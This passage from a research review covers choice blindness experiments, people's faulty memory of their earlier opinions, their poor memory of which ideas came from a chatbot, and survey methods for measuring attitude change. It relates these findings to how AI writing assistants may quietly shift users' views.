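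The evidence that giving reasons increased the shift is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to give reasons, but participants chose which false answers to accept. Those who had to give reasons corrected about 55% of the false answers, and the others about 45%, so the accepted answers in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people or concerned different kinds of opinion. Across all false answers, accepted or not, having to give reasons added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, which could be due to chance. This comparison could also hide a real effect, since giving reasons may help some people catch the false answer while shifting the opinions of the rest further.

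In the second experiment, longer arguments for accepted answers were not associated with larger shifts, although people spoke for between 36 seconds and more than four minutes. If the arguments themselves had persuaded people, those who argued for longer should have shifted more. Among corrected answers, those who took longer did shift slightly further towards the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that some of them began defending it before they realised it was wrong.

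These results fit self-perception theory better than most earlier experiments did. People in the classic essay studies knew they were writing against their own view, whereas people here believed they had given the answer themselves, so they could reasonably treat it as evidence of what they thought. Even people who gave no reasons shifted by about 20 points. Dissonance theory would predict some discomfort, but Strandberg says hundreds of interviews gave no sign that this was common.

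Strandberg and colleagues also suggest that people may have compromised between their memory of their original answer and the false one they had just seen. The accepted answers did end up roughly halfway between the two. On this view, the participants were not irrational, because a person's own questionnaire is normally a reliable record of her answers.

### Who corrects a false answer

People were more likely to correct a false answer if their original opinion was extreme and they felt sure of it. In the second experiment, they had rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 58 for those they accepted. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also corrected more of them. Involvement in politics made no detectable difference.

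A follow-up, *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), looked for a type of person who resists the trick. It used more divisive proposals, such as abolishing the Swedish monarchy, and the software could move an answer from one end of the scale to the other, for example from 99 to 1. Participants still corrected only 58.4% of the false answers. They were again more likely to correct an answer when their original opinion was extreme, but nothing else the researchers measured predicted who would correct one. The researchers had asked how important each issue was, how committed people were to their view, how much they enjoyed thinking, how much they valued consistency and how closely they followed politics. With 118 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of any of these.

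One woman in this study had strongly supported bringing back a tax on the rich, rating her support at 93. When the tablet showed 15, she explained that high earners have often studied hard and should not be punished for it. A man had rated his support for legal downloading of copyrighted material at 85, and the tablet showed 10. He argued that downloading costs people in the entertainment industry their income, but admitted that this was odd for him to say, since he downloaded things all the time, and said he felt "very split". His original view apparently still affected what he said, but he did not conclude that the answer shown was wrong.

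Correcting an answer protected people's opinions, but even those who did so almost never worked out where the error had come from. They said they had made a mistake or changed their minds.

### Weak opinions, politeness and hidden detection

Most participants apparently had opinions they could repeat a week later if nobody interfered, so a lack of real opinions probably does not explain why people accepted false answers. If they had marked the scale more or less at random, about half of the unaltered answers should have crossed the midpoint the next time, and far fewer did. Some of those answers expressed firm opinions, which would be stable anyway, but in the first experiment Strandberg and colleagues found that confidence made almost no difference to how far answers later moved. However, people accepted false answers mostly on questions where they were only moderately confident, so the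 results are weaker evidence about their firmest convictions.

People might also notice the switch but be too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled this out, but someone too polite to object during the experiment may stay polite in the interview. The 2016 election experiments allow a rough check. People corrected 12% of the false ratings when an experimenter handed them a paper form in the street, and 41% when they took part online. Politeness may explain part of this difference, but the online instructions also told people more about checking their ratings, and most people have seen a website malfunction, so they may have been quicker to suspect an error. Even with no experimenter present, the online participants left more than half of the false ratings uncorrected.

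Politeness is also unlikely to explain the shifts a week later. A participant who had only been humouring the experimenter would have little reason to change her answers on a new questionnaire, unless she remembered what she had said and wanted to be consistent.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, present the most direct challenge. They suspected that people often notice a switch but don't report it, which they call covert detection. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between photographs or faces on a computer, which switched the chosen image on 8 of 30 rounds. Pupils widen when people are surprised or aroused, and participants' pupils widened when the wrong image appeared, whether or not they reported the switch. After learning about the trick, participants also identified switched rounds that they had not reported. The researchers conclude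 that people noticed the switches but were reluctant to report them.

This is good evidence that failing to report a switch does not prove that a person missed it, but Grassi and colleagues go too far in calling it conclusive evidence of covert detection. A pupil can widen because an image is unexpected, even if the person doesn't realise that it is the one she rejected. People who have just learned that the software switched some images can also guess which ones, or work it out from their memory of the pairs. And only 11 people in the first experiment provided pupil data on the hardest cases, the switches that they reported neither during the task nor afterwards.

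Claire Petitmengin and colleagues had raised a different objection in 2013. They repeated the face experiment, but an interviewer guided some participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. These participants detected the switch much more often. This suggests that people can know more about their choices than they usually report, although describing a choice in detail may simply make it easier to remember.

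*From change blindness to choice blindness* reports another experiment, in which people took a memory test after the task and often identified the switched picture as the one they had chosen. Covert detection does not easily explain this, or the shifts in political opinion that lasted a week. People who knew that an answer was not theirs would have no reason to move towards it. The objections therefore cast more doubt on the detection rates for faces than on the finding that accepting a false answer can change someone's political opinions.

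### People who defended the wrong AI answer

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two AI answers is better. Wu tested whether the people making such judgements would notice if the software switched their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a page with one answer, labelled as the one they had selected as better, and were asked to explain why. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

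Participants detected 18 of the 200 switches (9%). One participant had correctly preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer saying that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant called it "specific and accurate".

That case was not typical. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the switched answer, while 34.5% described the answer the person had really chosen. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it". Wu regards the descriptions of the original answer as a possible sign of hidden memory. But some participants may have remembered why they chose an answer and typed that without rereading the page, in which case their explanations were true even though they missed the switch. Language models did the initial sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, although Wu checked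 their classifications by hand.

Twenty of the 50 participants (40%) showed some awareness of the manipulation. Eleven objected to at least one switch at the time, and nine others described the manipulation only in the final questionnaire. Each of these nine may have noticed earlier and said nothing, or worked it out only when asked.

Many of the choices may also have been close calls. Participants agreed with earlier raters of the same answers only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The study is therefore good evidence that people doing quick, paid comparisons of AI text often miss a switch. It provides little evidence about opinions that matter to them, and it did not test whether accepting a switched answer changed their later preferences.

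### AI text that departs from its author's view

In these experiments, researchers deliberately falsified people's answers, but an assistant could do something similar by accident when it rewrites a user's text. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI paragraphs that writers had edited and approved made the writers seem more extreme, more confident, more optimistic, less angry and better educated. The effects were smaller but still present when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph rather than from notes or a rating. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably reduce these effects.

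The AI version raised apparent confidence most for writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident. The increase was 18 points out of 100 for those near the bottom of the range and less than 3 points for those near the top. Perhaps the AI made hesitant people sound surer than they were, or perhaps some of them were sure of their opinion but struggled to express it, and the AI version came closer to what they thought. Finding out would require comparing readers' impressions with what the writers said about their own views, not just comparing the two paragraphs.

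Unlike participants in a choice blindness experiment, these writers knew that the AI had written the paragraph and could compare it with the one they had just written. Some who preferred the AI version may not have noticed that it overstated their view, while others may have noticed but accepted this because the writing was clearer.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly decided who could use a language model, but the people given access decided how much to use it. About half let it write much of the essay, while the others used it for information or advice, or hardly at all. People with no firm view on the question may be especially willing to let a model write the essay, so the neutral essays might partly reflect the writers' indifference rather than the model's influence.

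The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied. They had noticed a change, but not necessarily in the essay's conclusion, because an essay can sound unlike its author and still say what she thinks.

The same paper contains a closer parallel to a falsified answer. The researchers asked language models to revise essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the "persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. A model asked only to correct the grammar removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to "truly reap their advantages". This turned the student's doubt into a firm statement that also assumed the cars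 would eventually be worthwhile. The researchers did not show the revisions to the students, so nobody knows whether the students would have noticed the changes.

### What carries over to assistants

Choice blindness is most relevant where an assistant keeps or restates a record of what the user thinks. Suppose a woman tells an assistant she has mixed feelings about a ban on fracking. A month later, the assistant summarises her views for a letter to her representative and says she supports the ban. If she trusts the summary and does not have the original conversation in front of her, she may accept it, explain it to others and come to agree with it. The Swedish experiments suggest this could happen with opinions people hold fairly firmly, though less often with their most extreme ones.

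There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. Participants in the experiments thought they were looking at marks they had made minutes earlier. A user who reads a summary knows that a machine wrote it, so she can blame the machine rather than her memory if it looks wrong. The false answers also differed greatly from the originals, by about 36 points out of 100 in the election survey. If an assistant made a user's view sound 5 points more extreme, and she settled halfway between her original view and the assistant's version, as participants in the Swedish experiments roughly did, her opinion would shift by only 2 or 3 points. Frequent rewriting might add up to a larger shift, or users might learn to check the text, but these experiments did not test either possibility.

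Researchers could test the summary case by recording people's opinions, having an assistant summarise them some days later, and altering a random selection of the summaries. Showing half the participants their original words beside the summary would reveal how much the effect depends on not seeing the original. A final survey some weeks later would show whether people's opinions had moved towards the altered version.

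Ordinary persuasion differs from choice blindness experiments because nobody changes what the person said before. When a chatbot argues for a policy, the user also knows that the argument came from the chatbot. So the finding that people accept about half of all false answers can't be used to estimate how many would miss a chatbot's influence. Autocomplete is closer to the experiments, because the suggested words become part of the user's own essay. But she saw those words and chose to keep them, so the essay accurately records what she wrote, though it may not reflect what she thought before she started.

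## What people remember of their earlier views and of where ideas came from

After someone writes an essay or has a conversation with an assistant, she can usually rely only on memory for what she thought beforehand. If she misremembers her old view as matching her new one, she won't notice the shift and will honestly report that her view didn't change. Decades before AI assistants existed, psychologists compared people's memories of their past opinions with written records and found that the memories tended to resemble the opinions people held when asked to remember.

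### Opinions recalled after an essay or a discussion

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell made one of the first such comparisons in 1970 to test self-perception theory, the idea that people infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Students wrote essays against their own opinions, then said what they thought now and what they had thought at the start. The two answers were highly correlated. Bem and McConnell took this as support for the theory because it suggested that the students experienced their old and new opinions as identical.

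A 1975 critique objected that the order of the questions could have produced the match. A student who has just answered one question may feel she should give the same answer to another that sounds almost identical, whatever she remembers. The critique included new data consistent with this explanation.

A high correlation between recalled and current ratings doesn't by itself show that anyone has misremembered. Suppose three writers began at 2, 3 and 4 on a rating scale and have moved to 5, 6 and 7. Even if they recall their old ratings perfectly, the recalled and current ratings have a correlation of 1, because every rating rose by the same amount. To find errors, researchers have to compare each recollection with the original record.

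In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman made that comparison after a discussion. As the psychologist Jeremy Dean recounts in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they asked high school students about several social issues, including whether busing children to different schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students met in groups whose members all supported busing or all opposed it. In each group, the researchers had planted someone who argued persuasively for the other side, and the students' opinions shifted toward that side.

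When the researchers asked what they had originally thought, students who had opposed busing recalled being much more favourable to it than they had been, and those who had supported it recalled having opposed it. The students said the discussion had not changed their views much and had, if anything, confirmed them. They seem to have noticed neither the shift nor its cause, although some may have been reluctant to admit that a stranger had persuaded them. A control group that had no discussion recalled its earlier opinions correctly. Dean concludes that the errors had nothing to do with forgetting, but the control group could have been right for another reason, discussed below.

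### What students remembered about spanking

The most detailed laboratory evidence comes from *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), which studied beliefs (what people take to be true) rather than attitudes (which include how they feel about it). At the start of a semester, psychology students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The question was part of an online survey that included unrelated questions for other experiments. Wolfe and Williams invited students to take part only if they had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. They chose the topic partly because they expected few students to know the research or have children, which should make the students' beliefs easier to change.

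Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words about the research. The researchers randomly assigned each student a text that supported or contradicted their belief. After tests on the text, the students rated their belief again on a sheet of paper. The experimenter took the sheet away and gave them another, which asked them to circle the answer they had given at the beginning of the semester. A second experiment with 117 new students was similar, except that they read the text on paper and studied it as they would for an exam.

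The table shows the average ratings. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scores of students who believed in spanking, so that 1 is the firmest version of every student's original belief and 5 means "unsure".

| Text the students read | Recorded at the start | After reading | Recalled starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted their belief (first experiment) | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Contradicted their belief (second experiment) | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
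| Supported their belief (first experiment) | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Supported their belief (second experiment) | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In both experiments, students who read a text that contradicted their belief changed that belief by about 1.8 points, but they remembered their starting belief as only about 0.4 points away from their new one.

Some of this would probably have happened without the text, because people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones next time. Suppose a student would usually circle 4 but circled 2 on the first survey. Weeks later she circles 4 and recalls having circled 4 before. The researchers would count a two-point change and a two-point memory error, even though her usual view never changed and she remembers it well.

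The students who read a text they agreed with help to correct for this, because the researchers had selected them in the same way. Their ratings also drifted towards the middle, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Subtracting their changes from those of the other students leaves an effect of about 1.4 points on current beliefs and 0.9 points on recalled ones, in both experiments. So roughly two-thirds of the effect on students' beliefs also appeared in their memories of what they had believed before. (The comparison is imperfect, because reading a text they agreed with may have kept some students' beliefs firmer than reading nothing would have.)

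In the experiment on writing about social media with an opinionated assistant, recalled opinions likewise shifted about 70% as far as current ones. Participants' opinions were not recorded beforehand, but Wolfe and Williams's results make it more plausible that participants really misremembered them.

Wolfe and Williams also used a statistical model to examine how the text had affected students' memories of their earlier beliefs. Nearly all of this effect seemed to come through the text's effect on belief, which fits the idea that people infer their old belief from their present one. But the researchers measured both belief change and memory error against the same starting rating, so an unusual answer on the first survey would increase both. The two would therefore be somewhat related even if people did not make this inference.

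Students who understood the text better were not detectably more accurate about their old belief. In the first experiment, students judged which of 60 sentences had appeared in their text and answered ten questions about it. In the second, they took the same sentence test and listed as much of the evidence on each side as they could. No correlation between these scores and the accuracy of recollection was larger than 0.19. With about 60 students in each group, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the experiments could have missed a weak relationship. The results still suggest that students can know what they have read without knowing how much it changed their belief.

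### Testing the order of the questions

Wolfe and Williams always asked for the current belief first, so the 1975 objection could apply to their experiments too. Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014), from the same department, tested the objection with a different topic in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*. Students read a text that contradicted their recorded belief about whether television violence causes real violence. Some then rated their current belief before recalling their old one, and others did the reverse.

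The average memory error was 1.47 points when students gave their current belief first and 1.98 points when they gave their recollection first, a difference that chance could explain. In both orders, students' current beliefs predicted their recollections better than their earlier recorded beliefs did. Students who answered the memory question first had not yet given a new rating that they might feel obliged to match. The order of questions may have strengthened the match between current and recalled views in Bem and McConnell's experiment, but people make this kind of error even when they answer the memory question first.

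Some of the error was probably ordinary imprecision. The students were also off by 0.7 to 0.9 points when they recalled their beliefs on topics the text did not cover, such as how social media affects relationships. The comparison is rough because the researchers had selected students for their strong answers about television and not about the other topics.

In a third group, an experimenter told students their original rating, supposedly to check the records, before asking for their current belief. Their beliefs changed by 1.72 points on average, compared with 2.51 and 2.73 points in the other two groups. Students may have wanted to seem consistent in front of the experimenter, or they may have treated their old answer as a reason to doubt their new one. If reminders generally have this effect, researchers who show people their earlier answers may reduce the shift they are trying to measure.

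This result fits self-perception theory better than the biased scanning account, which predicts that merely seeing an old rating makes little difference. The students read a text rather than writing one, so the result is only indirect evidence about essay writers.

Students who remembered their old beliefs more accurately were also somewhat more interested in reading further articles on both sides of the question of television violence (a correlation of 0.26). Perhaps people who know that reading has changed their mind see more point in reading. Or students who were already interested in the subject might have found it easier to remember what they used to think.

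### Recalled and recorded political opinions

A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so researchers can check people's memories of opinions that changed in ordinary life. In 1986, Gregory Markus analysed a panel of American parents and their adult children who had stated their political positions in 1973 and tried to recall them in 1982. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their 1982 positions than to their 1973 ones.

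People also misremember how they voted. Schoen (2011), in *Does ticket splitting decrease the accuracy*, cites panel studies from several democracies in which many people named the party they currently preferred instead of the one they had voted for. Such answers make voters look more loyal to their parties than they are.

A panel study of the 2016 American presidential election shows how such errors can arise within a few months. In *From Primary to Presidency* (Grady, Ditto and colleagues, 2023), 602 people recruited online rated Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable) in May 2016. Just before the election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to recall their May ratings. In January 2017, 329 gave new ratings and recalled their pre-election ones.

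Among Democrats who had not supported Clinton in the primary, her average rating rose from 42 in May to almost 51 just before the election. By then, they recalled having rated her at 47 in May. They remembered less than half of the change, a rise of under 4 points instead of 8.5.

Across the four candidates, people's November ratings predicted their recollections of their May ratings better than their actual May ratings did. Among people who gave the same rating in May, a difference of one standard deviation in the November rating went with a difference of 0.58 standard deviations in the recalled rating. Among people who gave the same rating in November, a difference of one standard deviation in the May rating went with a difference of 0.37 standard deviations in the recalled rating, so people had some memory of their earlier views.

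This comparison may exaggerate how much people's present opinions affect their memories. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that answers to some survey questions vary almost randomly over time. If a person's rating in May partly reflected her mood that day, she would be unlikely to reproduce it in November. But her mood in November could affect both her current rating and her recollection, because she gave them in the same survey. People also gave their current rating first and may have used it as a starting point for the memory question. Grady and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that someone who gives the same number for both dates may really believe her opinion has not changed.

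People remembered whom they had supported much better than how warmly they had felt. About nine in ten Democrats correctly recalled whether they had backed Clinton for the nomination. Among Republicans who had preferred another candidate, 25% said they had preferred Trump, while 13% of Trump's early supporters said they had preferred someone else. That difference could be due to chance. People may therefore easily forget a slight shift in opinion caused by an assistant, but they would be more likely to remember changing sides.

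In January, Grady and colleagues explained to participants how current attitudes can distort memory and asked whether this might have happened to them. Only 24% of the 326 replies accepted that it might have. The other 76% did not all deny it, since some did not mention memory at all. Still, one person whose rating of Clinton or Trump had changed by more than 30 points wrote, "I feel the same way now as then." Confidence did not indicate accuracy either. People who felt surer of their memory of their May ratings gave answers that followed their current ratings slightly more closely.

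### Working backwards from the present

To explain why people misremember their earlier attitudes, Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that they start from their present attitude and then apply an implicit theory, a usually unspoken assumption about how much attitudes of that kind change over time. If they think of their opinion as stable, they conclude that they used to think much the same as they do now.

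Suppose a woman's agreement that the death penalty should be illegal has risen from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. If asked what she used to think, she notices that she leans towards agreeing, assumes she always has, and answers 4. A friend whose rating has stayed at 2 reasons the same way and answers 2, which is correct only because her opinion didn't change.

This could also explain why the control group in the busing experiment recalled their earlier opinions so accurately. No discussion had changed those students' opinions, so assuming stability would have given them the right answer even if they had forgotten their original opinion. Both groups may have forgotten and reported their current opinion instead, so Dean's conclusion that the other students' errors had nothing to do with forgetting does not follow.

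Wolfe and Williams also suggest that people may rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. After reading about spanking, students would find the text's arguments and their reactions to them easier to recall than a rating they had given weeks earlier. They might have made up that first rating on the spot, and so remembered it only weakly. The two explanations are compatible, since someone could start from her current belief both because it comes to mind first and because she assumes it is an old one.

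A third explanation is that people want to appear consistent, to themselves or to others. In the election study, people who said they valued consistency did not show detectably more bias, but the researchers measured this with only three questions. The explanation also may not fit people who do not notice their opinions changing. Hessler and colleagues point out that someone who changes her memory to escape the discomfort of inconsistency must first have noticed, at some level, that her opinion changed.

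Ross's account predicts that people who expect to have changed, but have not, will remember their past as more different from the present than it was. Michael Conway and Ross found an example in 1984, when students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students still on the waiting list showed no such bias, and the course had not detectably improved grades. The students who took it apparently expected it to work, and preserved that belief by lowering their estimate of their original skills.

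People can also overestimate how far their opinions have moved. In experiments that Wolfe and Williams review, people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue. When asked directly, they often said their attitudes had become more extreme, but their ratings from before and after reading generally did not show this. A person's report that an argument moved her can therefore be wrong even if she remembers the argument well.

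If Ross is right, what people believe about AI could affect whether they notice its influence. A writer who sees autocomplete as a way to type faster has no reason to expect it to change her opinion, so she would assume that she has always held her current one. Someone who has heard that chatbots are very persuasive might remember disagreeing with a chatbot more strongly than she did. The experiments on recalled beliefs did not test these predictions with AI users, but they suggest that a user's expectations could make the same shift seem smaller or larger than it was.

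### How people judge where an idea came from

Remembering an old opinion is different from remembering who supplied an argument. A writer might remember that the assistant suggested a point about wrongful executions but forget that she used to support the death penalty. Or she might remember changing her mind but think she came up with the point herself.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes the source monitoring framework as the dominant theory of source memory. According to this framework, people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. For example, a writer may infer that she read a sentence because she remembers how it looked when it appeared on the screen, or that she wrote it because she remembers struggling to find the words. When such details are missing or could fit either source, people rely on cues such as how familiar an idea feels or how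 easily it comes to mind.

These cues can lead to unconscious plagiarism, in which a person sincerely takes someone else's idea for her own. Researchers have found this in groups that brainstorm or recall information together. Producing something usually helps a person recognise it later, but does not always help her remember who produced it. Zindulka and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants alternated between writing their own solutions to word puzzles and copying sentences from the experimenter, and later misjudged the source of much of the material. People who program as a sideline to their main work have also often mistaken copied code for their own.

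Writers may find an assistant's text particularly easy to confuse with their own because it fits the sentence they have started, appears in the same document and can be edited immediately. Its fluent style may also make it feel familiar when they reread it.

### Remembering which ideas came from a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people can make this distinction a week later. They recruited 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant suggested five short ideas for each of eight practical problems, such as reducing ocean plastic pollution, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea.

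A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. Participants alternated between working with the chatbot and alone, so the 40 finished solutions covered all four combinations of ideas and sentences produced with or without its help. To make people use the chatbot's text, the software required them to copy from it and let them delete words but not type new ones. When participants worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and disabled pasting.

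About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on the solution. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, answered the same question about the sentence, and rated how sure they were of each answer. Only 18 of the 184 had guessed beforehand that they would be asked to remember their earlier work, so few are likely to have kept notes.

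| How the solution was made | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at identifying the source of AI ideas that they had explained in their own words. They correctly credited the chatbot with only 38% of these ideas, below the 50% expected from guessing, and claimed most of them as their own. They also credited the chatbot with about 36% of their own ideas that it had explained. Participants saw only the sentences, not the original ideas, so they may have assumed that whoever seemed to have written a sentence also came up with the idea.

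Averaged over the two kinds of sentence, people claimed about four in ten of the chatbot's ideas as their own and credited it with about two in ten of theirs. Errors about who wrote the sentences were less common, at around 15%, and about equally frequent in both directions.

A person who correctly names the source of an idea or sentence may have guessed rather than remembered. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two. In the model, someone who recognises a solution either remembers its source or guesses. The researchers estimated that people remembered the source 39% of the time for ideas and 62% for sentences. When they guessed, they chose the AI 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences.

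The chance of a correct answer about an AI idea is therefore the chance of remembering the source plus the chance of forgetting it and guessing correctly. That is 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43, or about 65%. For a person's own idea, it is 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57, or about 74%. By this estimate, at least two in five correct answers about ideas were guesses. The model averages over all four ways of making a solution, so it does not reproduce the particularly poor results for AI ideas that people had explained themselves.

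Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about the idea's source was 85 when both the idea and the sentence were their own. It was 80 when the idea came from the chatbot and the sentence was theirs, although accuracy was 55 percentage points lower. In those cases, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. They also claimed to remember working on 39% of the unfamiliar solutions to problems they had seen before, so some of their confidence probably came from recognising the problem.

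### Why the chatbot's ideas were hard to place

The experiment shows that people can lose track of what a chatbot contributed, but it doesn't show that chatbots are worse than other sources, because no group worked with another person or copied ideas from a website. Typing one's own idea also takes more thought than pasting one in, and this difference in effort could have impaired memory for pasted ideas from any source.

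The procedure may also have made it unusually hard for people to tell the chatbot's ideas from their own, because they worked through 40 solutions in about 75 minutes and kept switching between the two. Someone who uses an assistant for a single letter could remember much more clearly what it did. But autocomplete mixes the two sources within a sentence, which could make them harder to separate than in this experiment, where the chatbot had its own panel beside the text.

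The results for ideas are more relevant to opinionated assistants than the results for sentences. If a writer puts an assistant's argument into her own words, the sentence may remind her only of writing it. In the experiment on social media posts, people often wrote about topics the assistant had suggested without accepting its exact words. Zindulka and colleagues' results give most reason to expect confusion about where ideas came from in such cases, although neither study tested what writers of opinion pieces remember a week later.

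### Forgetting a source and missing its influence

Zindulka and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and they chose problems unlikely to seem opinionated. Their results do not show that forgetting the source of a text is the same as failing to attribute an attitude shift to that text, and a person can do either without the other.

The students who read about spanking had just finished the text and taken tests on what it said when they answered questions about their old belief, so they could hardly have forgotten where the arguments came from. Yet they remembered their old belief as closer to the new one than it had been. Similarly, most students in Nisbett and Wilson's detergent experiment remembered the word pairs without recognising their influence.

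Someone may forget whether she read an argument in a newspaper or heard it from a chatbot, but know that it changed her mind about fracking. She has noticed the shift and remembers the reason, but can't attribute it to the right source. Another person might claim a chatbot's idea for cutting plastic waste as her own without having changed any of her opinions.

Forgetting where an argument came from could still help its influence last. A writer who remembers that an argument came from a biased assistant has a reason to look for the other side. If she later thinks the argument was her own, she loses that reason and may trust the argument more. To test this, researchers could mark the assistant's contributions in colour for a random half of writers, then compare the two groups' source memory and opinions some weeks later. If the colour improved source memory but both groups' opinions had shifted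 equally, the shift probably doesn't depend on poor source memory to last.

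## Measuring a shift without relying on memory or self-report

If people recall an old opinion as closer to their present one than it really was, a researcher who relies on their memory will underestimate how far they moved. Suppose that a person's recalled baseline lies a fraction b of the way from her true baseline to her current view. If b is 0, she remembers perfectly. If b is 1, she believes she has always thought what she thinks now. Then:

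reported change = (1 − b) × true change

For example, a woman moves from 2.0 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and her b is 0.7. She recalls starting at 2.7, so she reports a change of 0.3 points when the true change was 1.0.

In the experiments on beliefs about spanking, roughly two-thirds of the text's effect on current beliefs also appeared in recalled ones. A study that relied on those students' memories would have found only about a third of the effect. Dividing the reported change by 1 − b is an unreliable correction for other studies because b probably varies with the topic, the delay and what people expect. The correction doubles the reported change if b is 0.5 and multiplies it by five if b is 0.8. The formula also covers only errors that pull memories towards the present, so it doesn't apply to the students who took a study-skills course and recalled an improvement that their original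 ratings did not support.

### Adjusting for recalled views removes part of the effect

Researchers who compare randomly assigned groups often adjust for people's starting views to make the comparison more precise. This is safe when those views were recorded before people used the assistant, but the assistant can affect how people recall their starting views afterward.

Suppose two groups both start at 3.0. The control group stays there, while an opinionated assistant moves its users to 3.5, so its true effect is 0.5 points. If b is 0.7, the assistant's users recall starting at 3.35, and the control group correctly recalls 3.0. A researcher who subtracts each group's recalled baseline from its current view will find an effect of only 0.15 points.

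Researchers more often use regression, which in effect compares users with members of the control group who recall the same starting view. Suppose that, within each group, people who recall a baseline one point higher have current views 0.8 points higher on average. The regression subtracts 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.28 points, and leaves an effect of 0.22 points. The result may also look precise, because recalled and current views are closely related.

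In the first experiment on writing about social media, the assistants shifted recalled views by 14% of a standard deviation and current views by about 20%. Subtracting the recalled shift from the current one would leave only about 6%, so it is better to treat recalled views as a second result of the experiment. In the example above, the groups differ by 0.35 points in recalled views and by 0.5 in current views. Dividing 0.35 by 0.5 gives 0.7, the share of the shift that would be missed by using recalled views as the baseline.

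### Asking people how much they changed

A researcher could instead ask people directly whether something changed their view, as pollsters often do. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. In one case, pollsters asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Of these voters, 29% said "more likely".

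Graham and Coppock call this the change format, and argue that many people respond to it by reporting their current attitude instead of how it changed. This is called response substitution. Moore's supporters, for example, probably meant that they supported him anyway.

To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock let a random group of people say how much they supported a politician or policy before asking what had changed. This lowered the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points. The effect was especially large when people read a list of provisions in President Trump's 2017 tax law. According to *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, 70% of Republicans said the list made them more supportive of the law, but only 30% did so if they had first said how much they supported it. These groups had only 37 and 47 people.

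Graham and Coppock propose the counterfactual format. People first state their current view, then answer the same question again while imagining that they did not know a particular piece of information. The difference between the two answers shows how much they believe the information affected them.

Randomised experiments compared the two formats using ten pieces of information that few participants would have known. One was an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to support him.

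| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change format | 87% said "less likely" to support him | 57% said "no change" |
| Counterfactual format | Support fell by 0.49 points | Support fell by 1.07 points |
| Randomised experiment | Support rose by 0.02 points | Support fell by 2.01 points |

The change format suggested that the accusation reduced support for Cornish mainly among Democrats. In the experiment, the accusation reduced his support among Republicans but hardly changed it among Democrats, presumably because few of them would have supported him anyway. The counterfactual format correctly suggested a larger effect among Republicans, but it underestimated that effect and suggested one among Democrats that the experiment did not find.

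Ten pieces of information and two parties gave 20 comparisons. The change format pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of them, and the counterfactual format did so in three. These counts only approximate error rates, because chance largely decides the direction of the experimental estimate when information has almost no effect. In six of the 20 comparisons, the counterfactual format's estimate still differed from the experimental one by more than chance would easily explain.

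Smaller reported changes are not always more accurate. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people asked in the change format said they had become more concerned about COVID, compared with 17% in the counterfactual format. The company took the lower figure as a sign of accuracy, but it would need an experimental estimate to establish that.

The wording of the hypothetical question also matters. *Counterfactual format* includes a sample question about how confident people would have been in vaccines if the researchers had asked them before the announcement of a pause. People could answer by trying to remember their earlier confidence, which would make the measurement depend on memory again.

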